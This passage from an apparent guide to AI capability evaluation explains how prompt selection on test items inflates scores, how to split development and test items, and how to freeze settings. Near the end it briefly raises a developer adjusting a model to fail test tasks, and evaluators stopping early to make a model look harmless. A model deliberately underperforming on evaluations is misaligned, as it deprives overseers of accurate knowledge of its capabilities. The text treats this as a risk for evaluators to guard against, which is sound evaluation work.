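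Choosing prompts on the test data can inflate the final score even if the evaluator sees only overall scores. Suppose an evaluator makes ten small decisions about a prompt, such as whether a line break should follow "Answer:", and each time keeps whichever of two versions scores higher on the same 100 items. Suppose also that none of the decisions makes any true difference, and that the two versions' results correlate at 0.9 each time. Each choice then adds about 0.9 points by chance. If these gains add up, the final prompt scores almost nine points too high, even though the evaluator compared only two prompts at a time and probably wouldn't call the process a search.

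Hu and Tang measured how much higher a prompt scores on the items used to choose it than on other items. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of selection items. They also scored the instructions on 600 items not used for selection. After up to 20 rounds with 16 selection items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those 16 items than on the 600. With 256 selection items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

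Most rewrites after the first round were harmful. Only 4% to 39%, depending on the setting, improved on the instruction they would have replaced. A log of the selection scores would still have shown steady progress, because the program accepted only rewrites that appeared to help.

Larger selection sets led to better instructions on TREC, a question-sorting task, but not on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. In one setting, Hu and Tang drew new selection items in every round, but this did not raise the final accuracy. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used removed the bias from the estimated gain on average, though a single estimate was still off by about six points.

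Optimisers that read individual questions can overfit in a second way, by writing what they learn from those questions into the prompt. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller models on five benchmarks. GPT-5 saw results on the validation items, which were also used to choose the winning prompt, but not on the test items. Across the 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items. On a legal task with 25 validation items, one model gained 12 points on those items but lost two on the test items.

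Mitra and Mahmud then deliberately broke the rule by giving the optimiser the test examples as feedback. Accuracy on those examples was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they were withheld. Choosing among a few finished prompts could hardly produce a 22-point gap.

### A tie on 24 items

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) gives a clear example of a development set that was too small for its purpose. Ji built a judge from three copies of one model, which discuss whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. One copy was told to act as a skeptic, one as an advocate and one as a domain expert. An automatic search then rewrote these instructions, and different search orders produced different pipelines.

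| Pipeline | 24 development items | 120 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 15 right (62.5%) | 64 right (53.33%) |
| New instructions for the skeptic | 16 right (66.7%) | 71 right (59.17%) |
| New instructions for the domain expert | 16 right (66.7%) | 61 right (50.83%) |

The two rewritten pipelines tied at 16 of 24 on the development items, so those scores gave no basis for choosing between them. On the held-out items they differed by 8.34 points, with one scoring above the original pipeline and the other below it. This is unsurprising, because the standard error of a score of 16 out of 24 is almost ten points, and one item is worth more than four. Detecting an 8.34-point gap at two standard errors takes about 280 items if the pipelines' errors are independent, or 140 if they correlate at 0.5.

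The 8.34-point difference probably overstates the true one, because Ji ran eight configurations on the same 120 items and these two had the highest and lowest scores. The best pipeline's lead over the original has a p-value of 0.0156 when taken alone, but about 0.11 after a correction for the seven alternatives that Ji tried. Repeated runs of the unchanged original varied by about 3.3 points. Once someone uses a held-out set to choose a configuration, that configuration's score on the set is no longer an independent test.

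Ji also compared the best pipeline with the original on a second set of 120 items, where the best pipeline scored 5.00 points higher. This result is the better evidence because Ji had already chosen the pipeline using other data.

### Choosing a prompt from five examples

All of this assumes that the evaluator has plenty of labelled items to choose with. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho asked what happens without them. The phrase "few-shot" suggests that a handful of examples is enough, yet researchers had often used hundreds or thousands more to find a prompt that worked. They separated three settings that earlier work had run together:

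| Setting | Labelled examples from the task | Labelled examples from other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True few-shot learning | A few, which must serve for every decision | None |
| Tuned few-shot learning | A few for the prompt, and a large validation set for choosing it | None |
| Multi-distribution few-shot learning | A few | Many, for learning or for choosing a method |

Brown and colleagues' evaluation of GPT-3, with its development sets, belongs in the second row.

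The main experiment used LAMA, a benchmark of facts in which the model completes a sentence such as "The birthplace of Dante was". It covers 41 relations, such as place of birth. Perez, Kiela and Cho collected an average of 12 prompts for each relation and tested nine models, from an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3. They limited themselves to five labelled examples for each relation.

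Perez, Kiela and Cho used those five examples to choose prompts in two ways. In cross-validation, the model sees four examples in the prompt and predicts the fifth, with each example held out in turn. In minimum description length, the model predicts each example from the ones before it. Both methods score a prompt by the probability the model gives to the right answer, because counting correct answers over five items would produce many ties. They averaged the results over all 120 possible orders of the examples so that one unlucky order could not determine which prompt was chosen.

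Neither method worked well. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt on held-out data, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

Choosing a prompt by cross-validation is riskier than the averages suggest. For most of the models, the chosen prompt had only about a 56% chance of beating an average prompt, and roughly a quarter of the time it was worse by about 13%. Going from five labelled examples to 40, on the models small enough to test this way, brought no consistent improvement, and neither did more computation. Results were similar on three classification tasks, even with only three or four prompts to choose from.

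The choice of data also changed which models and methods looked better. A smaller model with a prompt chosen on held-out data often beat a larger one whose prompt was chosen using only five examples. ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE, trains a model on 32 examples per task. Its average score was 77.2 when Perez, Kiela and Cho chose its settings on validation data and 73.0 when they used cross-validation on the 32 examples. The lower score is below the published results of two earlier methods that ADAPET had appeared to outperform. Perez, Kiela and Cho concluded from these and the prompt results that earlier work had overestimated few-shot ability.

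They also tested whether a prompt that suits one model suits another. On a scale where a model's average prompt scores 0 and its own best prompt scores 100, the largest GPT-3 scored 39 with the next largest model's best prompts. With the smallest model's best prompts it scored –2, so an average prompt would have done as well. The highest score for any pair of models was 52. An evaluator who develops a prompt on one model and uses it for all the others therefore gives the first model an advantage.

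The 5 to 7 points are probably somewhat too high, for the same reason that the score of the best of 20 prompts is too high. The "best" prompt for each relation was the one with the highest accuracy on the same roughly 120 items used to score it. If the true accuracies of a relation's prompts had a standard deviation of ten points, luck would account for up to three points by the formula above. The transfer scores have a similar flaw, since each model's own best prompt defines the top of the scale.

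LAMA's scoring may also exaggerate the gap, because it counts an answer as correct only if the model's single most probable token is a listed answer. Hua and colleagues have since found that strict matching accounts for much of the apparent difference between prompts. Newer models are also less sensitive to wording, so the gap may be smaller for them. It is surely still hard to choose the best of 12 prompts using five examples, because five examples provide very little information about how the prompts compare.

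### Two questions a few-shot score can answer

Whether earlier work "overestimated" few-shot ability depends on what the score is for. Perez, Kiela and Cho ask how well a model would perform for a user with only five labelled examples. This is what a small archive needs to know if it wants to sort its letters but has time to label only five. If researchers chose the prompt using a thousand labelled letters, their score would lead the archive to expect better results than it would get.

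An evaluator of capability wants to know what anyone could get from the model. If some prompt makes the model answer 70% of questions correctly, then the model can answer 70% of them, however many examples it took to find that prompt. Someone who wants to misuse the model, or simply to get good work out of it, may have far more than five examples, or may need none because they can copy a good prompt from someone else. Restricting the prompt search to five examples would therefore make the score too low as a measure of capability.

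OpenAI's CLIP, a model that matches images with text, is known for its "zero-shot" accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Perez, Kiela and Cho noticed in the published code that CLIP's developers had tuned the prompts and label names on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The developers reported that this tuning raised accuracy by 5%. The result is sound evidence of what CLIP can do with good label names, but someone with a new set of categories and no labelled images should expect lower accuracy.

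Perez, Kiela and Cho also object that anyone with a large validation set could train on it instead. They therefore want tuned few-shot methods to be compared with ordinary training on the same total amount of data. This is fair when a method is said to need little data. A capability evaluator can accept the comparison, because further training is another way to elicit what a model can do.

What the evaluator of capability cannot do is reuse the test items. A large search is legitimate, but the score that comes out of it is still subject to selection bias. In the earlier example, 20 prompts had true accuracies that varied around 60% with a standard deviation of three points, and the evaluator chose among them using 100 items. The best of the 20 has a true accuracy of 65.6% on average. The prompt that the evaluator actually picks has 62.9%, and its score on the items used to pick it is 70.7%.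 The order of these three figures is not a coincidence:

$$E[\text{true accuracy of the chosen prompt}] \;\le\; \text{true accuracy of the best prompt} \;\le\; E[\text{highest observed score}]$$

The first inequality holds because the chosen prompt cannot be better than the best one. The second holds because the highest score is at least as high as the best prompt's score, which on average equals that prompt's true accuracy. A clean test therefore tends to underestimate what the best of these prompts could do, and a reused test tends to overestimate it.

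With more development items, the clean score gets closer to the best prompt's true accuracy. Using 1,000 items instead of 100 raises the chosen prompt's true accuracy from 62.9% to about 65.0% on average, which is 0.6 points below the best prompt's. The evaluator therefore needs a large development set to find a good prompt and separate test items to score it.

Evaluators should also search for prompts separately for each model, because prompts transferred poorly between the GPT models. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) argues that comparing models with unoptimised prompts can be misleading, and it tuned prompts on up to 200 training and 300 validation examples per dataset. That is a hundred times as many examples as Perez, Kiela and Cho allowed themselves, and it suits an evaluator who wants to know which model is more capable.

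## Development items from the same benchmark or from a separate suite

An evaluator who uses hundreds of labelled examples to search for a prompt can take them from the benchmark that will supply the reported score, but this leaves fewer items for the test. Using a separate suite keeps every benchmark item available for the test, but the resulting prompt may not suit the benchmark.

Evaluators separate development from testing in three ways, shown here for an invented benchmark of 200 arithmetic word problems:

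| Separation | Development items | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Split of one benchmark | 150 of its problems | The other 50 |
| Different tasks of the same kind | Arithmetic problems by other authors | All 200 |
| Different benchmarks | Science questions, logic puzzles and reading tests | All 200 |

A development suite is a development set made of separate tasks or benchmarks. If the development items are instead split off from the benchmark itself, the evaluator can fit the prompt to that benchmark's conventions, such as how fractions should be written. This is often legitimate, because a model that knows the answer should not lose marks for its format. A development suite makes it harder to overfit the prompt to one benchmark, but the evaluator also loses the legitimate fit to that benchmark's conventions.

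### Splitting one benchmark

MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, is already split into three sets. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) describes 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, with five exemplars per subject (the "development set"), 1,540 questions for choosing settings (the "validation set"), and 14,079 test questions. An evaluator comparing prompts should use the validation set, since the development set supplies the exemplars. At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is less than one point on the whole test, but nine points on a subject with 100 test questions, the fewest any subject has.

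Most benchmarks are smaller, and many have no split. For these, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests three sets with no items in common:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Trying things by hand |
| Tuning | 70% to 80% of items | Comparing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20% to 30% of items | The final score only |

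Evaluators should record how they allocated the items. According to a footnote, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters. MMLU has almost the reverse proportions, with about 10% of its questions (1,540) for choosing settings and nearly 90% for the test, because 1,540 are enough for most comparisons.

The Network also recommends using the exploratory set to check that results roughly match the developer's published scores, in case a provider is serving a degraded copy of the model. Five items are too few for this check, since each is worth 20 percentage points, so the tuning set would be better.

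Absolute size matters for the final score too. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a split that keeps a quarter of them for the final score leaves about 50. At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error (about 1.96 times the standard error) is 12.7 points with 50 items and 6.4 with all 198. A score of 70% on the 50 items is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of about 57% to 83%. When two models are compared, the margin on the difference between their scores is larger. If their errors are independent, it is 18 points with 50 items and nine with 198.

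Rotating the test items recovers some of the lost precision. The evaluator divides the benchmark into quarters, tunes a prompt on three of them, scores it on the fourth, and repeats this until every quarter has been tested. All 198 items then count towards the score, and no item is scored with a prompt that was tuned on it. But this takes four prompt searches, and the average score measures the search method rather than any one prompt.

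The share of a tuning gain that carries over to test items varies by benchmark. In Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, edited prompts raised scores on MMLU by 2.9 points on validation items and 2.6 on test items. On the other four benchmarks, the gains averaged 15.0 points on validation items and 8.9 on test items. Of the twelve edited prompts that improved validation scores, nine also improved test scores, and the other three each got one fewer test question right.

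### The price of a separate suite

With a development suite, all 198 items remain for the test and the margin stays at about six points. The suite can also be as large as the evaluator can afford, which makes the choice of prompt less dependent on luck. The price is transfer loss, meaning the points a prompt loses on the test because the evaluator tuned it on other tasks:

$$\text{transfer loss} = \text{score}_{\text{tuned on the test's own kind of item}} - \text{score}_{\text{tuned on the suite}}$$

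Suppose that every problem in a development suite has a whole number as its answer. Adding "Give one whole number" to the prompt raises the score on the suite from 70% to 78%, because the model stops writing units and unnecessary decimals. The test, however, includes problems about prices. The model correctly works out that a bill comes to 12.50, but rounds it to 13 as instructed and gets no mark. On the same test items, the plain prompt scores 68%, the prompt tuned on the suite 61%, and a prompt tuned on problems about prices 75%. The transfer loss is the 14-point difference between the two tuned prompts. The evaluator would have done better not to tune at all, since the 61% understates the model's capability by penalizing arithmetic it can do.

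Whether the price is worth paying depends on how far the suite and the test agree about which prompts are good. Take again 20 prompts whose true accuracies vary around 60% with a standard deviation of three points. An evaluator who chooses among them using 148 of the benchmark's own items gets a prompt that is truly 3.3 points better than the average one. Using 1,000 items from a development suite, the evaluator gets a prompt that is 5.0 points better on that suite. Let *r* be the correlation between the prompts' true accuracies on the suite and on the test. If those accuracies vary equally on both and are roughly normal, the expected gain on the test is

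$$r \cdot \kappa_K \cdot \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}} \approx 5.0\,r$$

where κ is the same multiplier as in the earlier best-of-20 calculation, *s* is the standard deviation of the true accuracies and *e* is the standard error of a score on the suite. The suite therefore leads to a better prompt if *r* is above about 0.67. If *r* is only 0.3, the gain is 1.5 points and the transfer loss is 1.8. Many evaluators would accept that to halve the margin of error. But the formula assumes that the prompts differ only modestly, and a prompt that makes the model answer in the wrong format can cost far more.

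### How well prompts transfer

The AI Security Institute describes current elicitation methods as often "poorly transferable across models and tasks". How well they transfer between tasks depends on how similar the tasks are.

Instructions tuned on one competition can transfer well to similar ones. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned instructions for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, then tested them on later AIME exams and on HMMT, a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT.

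| Test | Untuned | Tuned on two problems | Tuned on one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 47.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% |
| AIME 2026 | 54.4% | 62.2% | 51.3% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 40.7% | 45.4% | 38.6% |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 27.9% | 29.4% | 26.1% |

The table shows the better of two pairs of problems and the worse of two single problems, so it exaggerates the contrast. Tuning on the other pair raised the AIME 2025 score by only three points. Still, two problems were enough to help. Gao and colleagues had picked problems on which different prompts got very different results. Tuning on all 30 problems changed almost nothing, apparently because different prompts worked best on different problems and the effects cancelled out. A broad development suite can have the same weakness.

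They also ran GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, on the 2024 problems. The resulting prompt included advice about unit-length line segments between the two axes of a graph, apparently taken from one of those problems. The prompt scored 46.9% on AIME 2025, no better than the untuned prompt.

When tasks are less similar, the average score can rise even though scores on some datasets fall. *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning* (Choi, Baek and Hwang, 2025) tested general instructions on 14 datasets not used for tuning. Instructions tuned across several domains raised the average score from 32.2 to 41.4, and instructions tuned on other tasks in the same domain raised it to 44.5. But on two datasets that test grounding, or answering from supplied text, the cross-domain instructions lowered scores from 15.1 to 9.5 and from 11.6 to 7.7, while the same-domain instructions raised them to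 19.1 and 13.7.

Transfer can fail completely between unlike tasks. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) reports results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model using prompts tuned on one task for three others. HotpotQA requires combining several facts to answer a question, IFBench tests whether a model follows constraints on its output, HoVer requires checking claims, and PUPA requires removing personal details.

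| Prompt tuned on | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.3 | 81.1 | 10.0 | 46.6 |
| IFBench | 6.4 | 86.7 | 12.0 | 52.5 |
| HoVer | 4.4 | 76.7 | 64.0 | 52.7 |
| PUPA | 3.4 | 63.9 | 0.0 | 70.4 |

These tests had only 30 to 50 questions each, but sampling error could not explain a fall from 80.3 to 3.4. The fall may be partly due to how the experimenters transferred the prompts. Each original prompt was a set of instructions for separate steps, which they joined into one block of text for the new task. The lowest scores therefore probably reflect outputs of the wrong form more than a lack of ability, and an evaluator who saw only the 3.4 could underestimate what the model can do.

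The difficulty of the development tasks also affects how well prompts transfer. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) finds that prompts tuned on more complex games transferred best, because they included general advice on recovering from navigation errors and coordinating several steps. Prompts tuned on a door-opening game transferred badly. In a game that required completing subgoals in order, no prompt tuned on a different game scored above 15%.

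A development suite should share the test's answer format, include the unusual skills the test needs, and be about as hard. A more direct check is to try the same prompts on both suites and see whether they rank in the same order. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, made a similar comparison with models, using 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 models to group benchmarks that ranked the models similarly. That is not enough for choosing prompts, though, because two arithmetic benchmarks could rank models the same way while the instruction "Give one whole number" helps on only one of them.

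### Estimating the loss on a third suite

An evaluator can estimate transfer loss by using a third suite in place of the test, since measuring it on the test itself would require tuning on test items. The evaluator tunes a new prompt on half of the third suite, then runs it and the development-suite prompt on the other half. If the new prompt scores 74% and the development-suite prompt scores 69%, the estimated transfer loss is five points. Comparing that second prompt's scores on the development suite and the third suite would not work, because one suite may be harder than the other.

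An untuned prompt is worth running on the same items to see whether the tuning helps at all outside the development suite. The estimated gain from tuning will be rough, with a margin of error of about six points for 200 items, accuracy near 70% and a correlation of 0.5 between the two prompts' results. It is relevant only if the third suite differs from the development suite about as much as the test does. An evaluator who revises the prompt after seeing these results will need new tasks for another estimate.

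### Overlap that a split does not remove

A random split can put almost the same question in both the development set and the test set. If a benchmark has one problem about 7 trays of 12 rolls and another about 9 trays of 11, a prompt developed on the first may look better on the second than it would on a new kind of problem. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping all the items from one template, passage or source document in the same set.

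Related items also make the test score less precise than the same number of independent items would. Suppose 50 test questions come from ten passages, five per passage, and results within a passage have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the score is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, so the 50 questions provide about as much information as 23 independent ones. The margin of error at 70% accuracy rises from 13 points to 19.

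Different benchmarks can also overlap if they draw on the same public sources. MMLU's professional psychology questions, for example, come from freely available practice material for a licensing exam, which anyone building another benchmark could use. Mitra and Mahmud searched their optimised prompts for eight-word sequences from benchmark examples. This kind of search finds verbatim copies but misses paraphrases.

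If the test set leaked into the model's training data, the score may reflect memorised answers whichever prompt the evaluator uses, and no choice of development items can fix this. If the development items leaked, the prompt that scores best on them may be the one that best reproduces a memorised layout, which does not help on unseen questions. A model used to write prompts may also have been trained on the test and could put memorised content into the prompt. The Network notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of leaks.

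### Held-out benchmarks in the development of Olmo 3

Developers face the same choice when they use benchmarks to decide how to train a model. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger and colleagues built an evaluation suite of 43 tasks, more than four times as many as for its predecessor. The suite guided decisions such as which data to train on, so overfitting to it could affect the model's weights and not only a prompt. To detect such overfitting, they did not run Olmo 3 on four held-out benchmarks before release: MMLU Pro, DeepMind Math, LBPP (a coding test) and BBH (a reasoning test).

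Results for mathematics and coding show how hard it is to interpret such a check:

| Base model | Mathematics, development average | DeepMind Math, held out | Coding, development average | LBPP, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 61.9 | 29.6 | 39.7 | 21.8 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 53.9 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.0 | 40.3 | 36.3 | 11.8 |
| Gaperon 24B | 20.7 | 28.3 | 19.4 | 4.3 |

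Olmo 3 improved on Olmo 2 by 8.0 points on the development mathematics tasks and by 7.6 on the held-out DeepMind Math, so nearly all of the gain carried over. But it tied with Llama 3.1 70B on the development tasks and was almost 11 points behind on DeepMind Math, which looks like overfitting. In coding, Olmo 3's lead over Llama grew from 3.4 points on the development tasks to 10 on the held-out ones. Gaperon's results suggest another explanation for the mathematics gap, because it was 41 points behind Olmo 3 on the development tasks but almost level on DeepMind Math, which therefore probably measures something rather different. A drop on a different benchmark can come from overfitting or from the change of content, and these scores aren't enough to distinguish them.

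Many of MMLU Pro's questions come from MMLU, which is in the development suite, so MMLU Pro is a weaker check on overfitting than a benchmark with entirely new questions.

### METR's separate task set

METR, an organisation that evaluates whether AI models could act autonomously in dangerous ways, improved its scaffold using one suite of tasks. It then measured how much its elicitation raised scores on a mixed collection of new tasks of the same general kind. METR's *Resources* gives the reason as avoiding "possible overfitting to tasks which informed our scaffolding iteration". If METR had used the original tasks, the measured improvement would have included gains from any fixes that helped only on those tasks.

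The measured effect of elicitation could still be too large or too small. METR warns that it may have matched the difficulty of the new tasks too closely to the abilities of its best GPT-4 agents, which would exaggerate the effect. But a scaffold built around one suite may not suit another, which would reduce it.

Splitting the original suite would have left fewer long tasks for testing. Some of its tasks take experienced people up to a week, and METR had few at that level. METR's co-founder, Beth Barnes, told Filan in the interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that tasks are harder to build and check when only a few specialists can do them. She also described an evaluation as a protocol rather than just a dataset. In this protocol, evaluators use a development set of tasks to remove spurious failures, which are weak evidence about capability. They then run the test set and watch for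 signs that the measurement has gone wrong.

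## How a prompt is developed and frozen

After separating the development items from the test items, the evaluator repeatedly runs the prompt on the development items, reads the model's outputs and revises the prompt. The evaluator has to read the outputs because a score of 50% may mean that the model can't solve half of the problems, or that the marking program failed to parse half of its answers. After the last revision, the evaluator fixes every setting and runs the test.

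### The procedure step by step

1. Write down what the score is for, what the model may use (tools, tokens, attempts), which figure to report and when to stop.
2. Run a simple prompt on the development items to get a baseline.
3. Read the transcripts, which are the full records of input and output, for the failures and for some successes.
4. Sort the failures by cause and count them.
5. Change one thing, starting with the most common cause that looks fixable.
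6. Rerun all the development items.
7. Log the change, the reason for it and the new score, even if the change did not help.
8. Go back to step 3 until the stopping rule applies.
9. Freeze the prompt and every other setting.
10. Run the test set once.

A laboratory first decides what it wants to measure, because what counts as a fault depends on that objective. A laboratory testing whether one particular prompt suits a model can't rewrite the prompt without changing what it is testing. When the aim is to measure what the model can do, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that prompts may differ between models, as long as all the models are marked in the same way.

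Transcripts show why a model fails tasks. According to the AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would let the model solve more of them.

Changing one thing at a time lets an evaluator see the effect of each change. If the evaluator rewrites the exemplars and repairs the answer parser together, and the score rises by six items, the parser repair may have gained nine and the new exemplars lost three. But some changes help only in combination, so occasionally testing changes together is reasonable if the log records that they were tested together.

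Rerunning only the failed items would inflate the score. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 40 items right on any attempt, one run gives 20 right on average. A second attempt at the 20 failures adds 10 more on average, which raises the score to 75% even though the prompt is no better.

A stopping rule might end prompt development after a set number of versions, a set amount of spending, or three rounds in a row without a clear gain. It guards mainly against stopping too soon. Separate test items already deal with selection bias, but they can't correct a score that is too low because the evaluator gave up after two attempts. Someone who would prefer a low score, such as a developer hoping to show that a model is harmless, has a reason to give up early.

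Running the test "once" means one planned run. It can include several attempts at each item if the evaluator decided on them beforehand.

### Forty items and twenty failures

An evaluator tests a prompt on 40 development items from a hypothetical benchmark of arithmetic word problems. In the prompt, the evaluator requests written reasoning that ends with "The answer is" and a number. The model gets 20 items right, and the evaluator reads the transcripts of the other 20.

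| Cause of failure | Items | Possible fix | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parser missed a correct answer | 8 | Repair the parser | 8 |
| The output hit the token limit | 3 | Raise the limit | 3 |
| The model refused | 2 | Say that the questions are exercises | 2 |
| The reasoning was wrong | 7 | Better exemplars, or tools if the rules allow them | Unknown |

The parser, the program that extracts the answer from the output, accepts "The answer is 54" but not "The answer is 54 rolls". Repairing it is legitimate because the benchmark tests arithmetic, and the model did the arithmetic. The evaluator can rescore the saved outputs without running the model again, so the eight points are certain.

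The repaired parser must find the model's final answer without using the answer key, and the evaluator must apply it to all 40 outputs. Searching the whole output for the correct number would be illegitimate, because a model that worked out the correct answer of 54 and then subtracted the 30 sold rolls a second time would be marked correct despite its final answer of 24.

Raising the token limit is legitimate if the objective allows longer outputs and the new limit applies to every item. If the test is meant to measure what the model can do within 500 tokens, running out of tokens is a failure. The two refusals came on questions about doses of medicine. If the test measures arithmetic, the evaluator may add a sentence saying that all the questions are textbook exercises, but if it measures how a public assistant behaves, the refusals count toward the result.

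Together these fixes can bring the score to at most 20 + 8 + 3 + 2 = 33, or 82.5%. The other seven outputs are complete and readable, and their answers are wrong, so only better reasoning can turn them into successes. If the model samples its tokens at random, a rerun might get one of the seven right by luck, which is a reason to run each version several times. The ceiling also assumes that the five unfinished or refused answers would all have been right. The log shows what happens when they are not:

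| Version | Change | Right out of 40 | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 20 | |
| 1 | Parser accepts units | 28 | Re-marked saved outputs |
| 2 | Token limit raised from 500 to 2,000 | 30 | All three finished, one wrongly |
| 3 | Sentence about textbook exercises | 31 | Both answered, one wrongly |
| 4 | New exemplar about percentages | 31 | Gained one item, lost another; discarded |

The attempt in version 4 was also legitimate because the exemplar used a new problem. Copying one of the 40 questions and its solution into the prompt would have raised the development score but done little to raise the test score.

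If the evaluator had frozen the baseline, a test of 200 items would have lost about 40 correct answers to the parser alone.

### Searching for a prompt automatically

A program can take over the work of proposing and comparing prompts if it can mark the answers. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested two such programs from DSPy, a framework that treats the parts of a prompt as variables. The simpler one is bootstrap few-shot with random search, or BFRS:

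1. Run the model on training items with a plain instruction. Keep the items it gets right, with the output it wrote, as candidate exemplars.
2. Draw a random set of up to *K* candidates and put them in the prompt.
3. Score this prompt on the validation items.
4. Repeat until *N* prompts have scores, and return the best.

In symbols, the program picks the exemplar set

$$\hat{D} = \underset{D \in \{D_1, \dots, D_N\}}{\arg\max} \; \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{(x,y) \in V} \mu\big(\Phi_D(x), y\big)$$

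where *V* is the validation set, Φ with subscript *D* is the model prompted with the exemplars *D*, and μ is the mark for its answer to question *x* when the correct answer is *y*. Because the program keeps an output for its mark, an exemplar can contain faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

The other program, MIPROv2, also has a language model write candidate instructions. It tries combinations of instructions and exemplars, and uses the scores so far to decide which to try next.

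The comparison by Aali and colleagues covered six models and seven benchmarks from HELM, a testing framework with public leaderboards. They allowed at most three exemplars. BFRS ran 16 trials and MIPROv2 ran 13, with at most 100 validation items, and neither program had access to the test set.

| Prompt | Average test score |
|---|---|
| HELM's standard zero-shot prompt | 60.5% |
| The same instruction in DSPy's layout | 61.4% |
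| The DSPy layout with a request for written reasoning | 66.2% |
| Prompts from the two searches | 66.3% |

So nearly all the gain came from asking for reasoning, a change an evaluator could make by hand in a minute. The searches may have had too little data to do better, since a score of 70% on 100 validation items has a standard error of 4.6 points.

On MMLU-Pro the programs had only 35 validation items. MIPROv2's prompt for Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% on the test, compared with 64.7% for HELM's standard prompt and 68.5% for the simple request for reasoning. An evaluator who relied on the search without running a baseline would have understated the model's score by 12 points.

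A search also works around faults without identifying them. With the 40 arithmetic problems, BFRS would tend to choose exemplars that end in a bare number, because the broken parser can read answers in that format. This would recover some of the eight lost answers, but it would not reveal that the parser was broken, and it couldn't raise the token limit. It is therefore still worth reading the transcripts before starting a search.

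### What to freeze

Freezing the wording alone is not enough. In the same experiments, moving HELM's instruction into DSPy's layout raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on GPQA from 40.4% to 55.8% and lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's on GSM8K from 84.0% to 77.3%. The full list is longer than most published prompts suggest:

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Wording and layout | The exact text, with its spaces and line breaks |
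| Exemplars | Their text, labels and order, or the rule and random seed for drawing them |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, any cut-offs, and the number of outputs per item |
| Reasoning effort | The level, or the fact that the developer's default applies |
| Token limits | The limit per output and, for a task with several turns, the total |
| Answer parser or grader | The code, or the grading model's version and instructions |
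| Scaffold | Its version, tools, system prompt and rule for retries |
| Model | The exact version, the provider and any safeguards in force |
| Exceptions | Which errors lead to a rerun, and which runs the score leaves out |

The provider belongs on the list because, as the Network warns, two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. Outputs can also vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how the provider groups requests. Freezing the settings therefore doesn't guarantee identical answers, and repeated attempts are still useful for measuring the variation.

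A practical way to freeze files is to publish a fingerprint of them, a short string computed from their contents. Changing even one comma changes the fingerprint, so anyone can check later whether the files have changed.

### METR's three kinds of failure

The arithmetic case was easy to classify, but failures are harder to classify when an agent works for hours with tools. METR's 2024 guidelines explain how to treat failures in development and in the test.

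The evaluator wants to estimate what the model could do with a plausible amount of further work, because testing it exactly as delivered could miss risks. A thief or an employee might fine-tune the model, users will try many prompts, and a developer might have adjusted it to fail the test tasks. The evaluator therefore begins with basic elicitation, which gives the model at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, room to reason in writing, a command line, and some way to manage tasks too long for its context window. The evaluator then sorts the remaining failures.

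| Category | Definition | Examples | If it occurs in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | Unrelated to underlying ability, with an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off the instructions; the model refuses; it submits unchecked work with tokens to spare | Fix it |
| Real failure | No obvious fix | The model misunderstands a technical idea or loses track of earlier information | Leave it |
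| Tradeoff | An easy fix for this task may cause trouble on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it every time, or work on it in development and leave what remains |

A model's bad habit counts as a spurious failure if an attentive person without special knowledge could spot and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to identify it accurately, and it keeps recurring in the same direction. Always assuming the task is easier than it is would therefore be spurious, but a model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates its token use has a real failure, because its errors don't run in one direction.

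A similar rule applies when a model fails because it lacks knowledge. The failure is spurious if adding the same text to every prompt would help, such as the current date or an explanation of the tools, but real if the model needs a hint specific to one task. This test is useful for any sentence an evaluator wants to add to a few-shot prompt.

Under this scheme, the arithmetic case had ten spurious failures (eight parser failures and two refusals) and seven real ones. The three truncated outputs are spurious if the evaluator set the output limit too low by mistake, but they are a tradeoff if the model wastes tokens by checking every sum four times, because telling it to check less might cause errors elsewhere.

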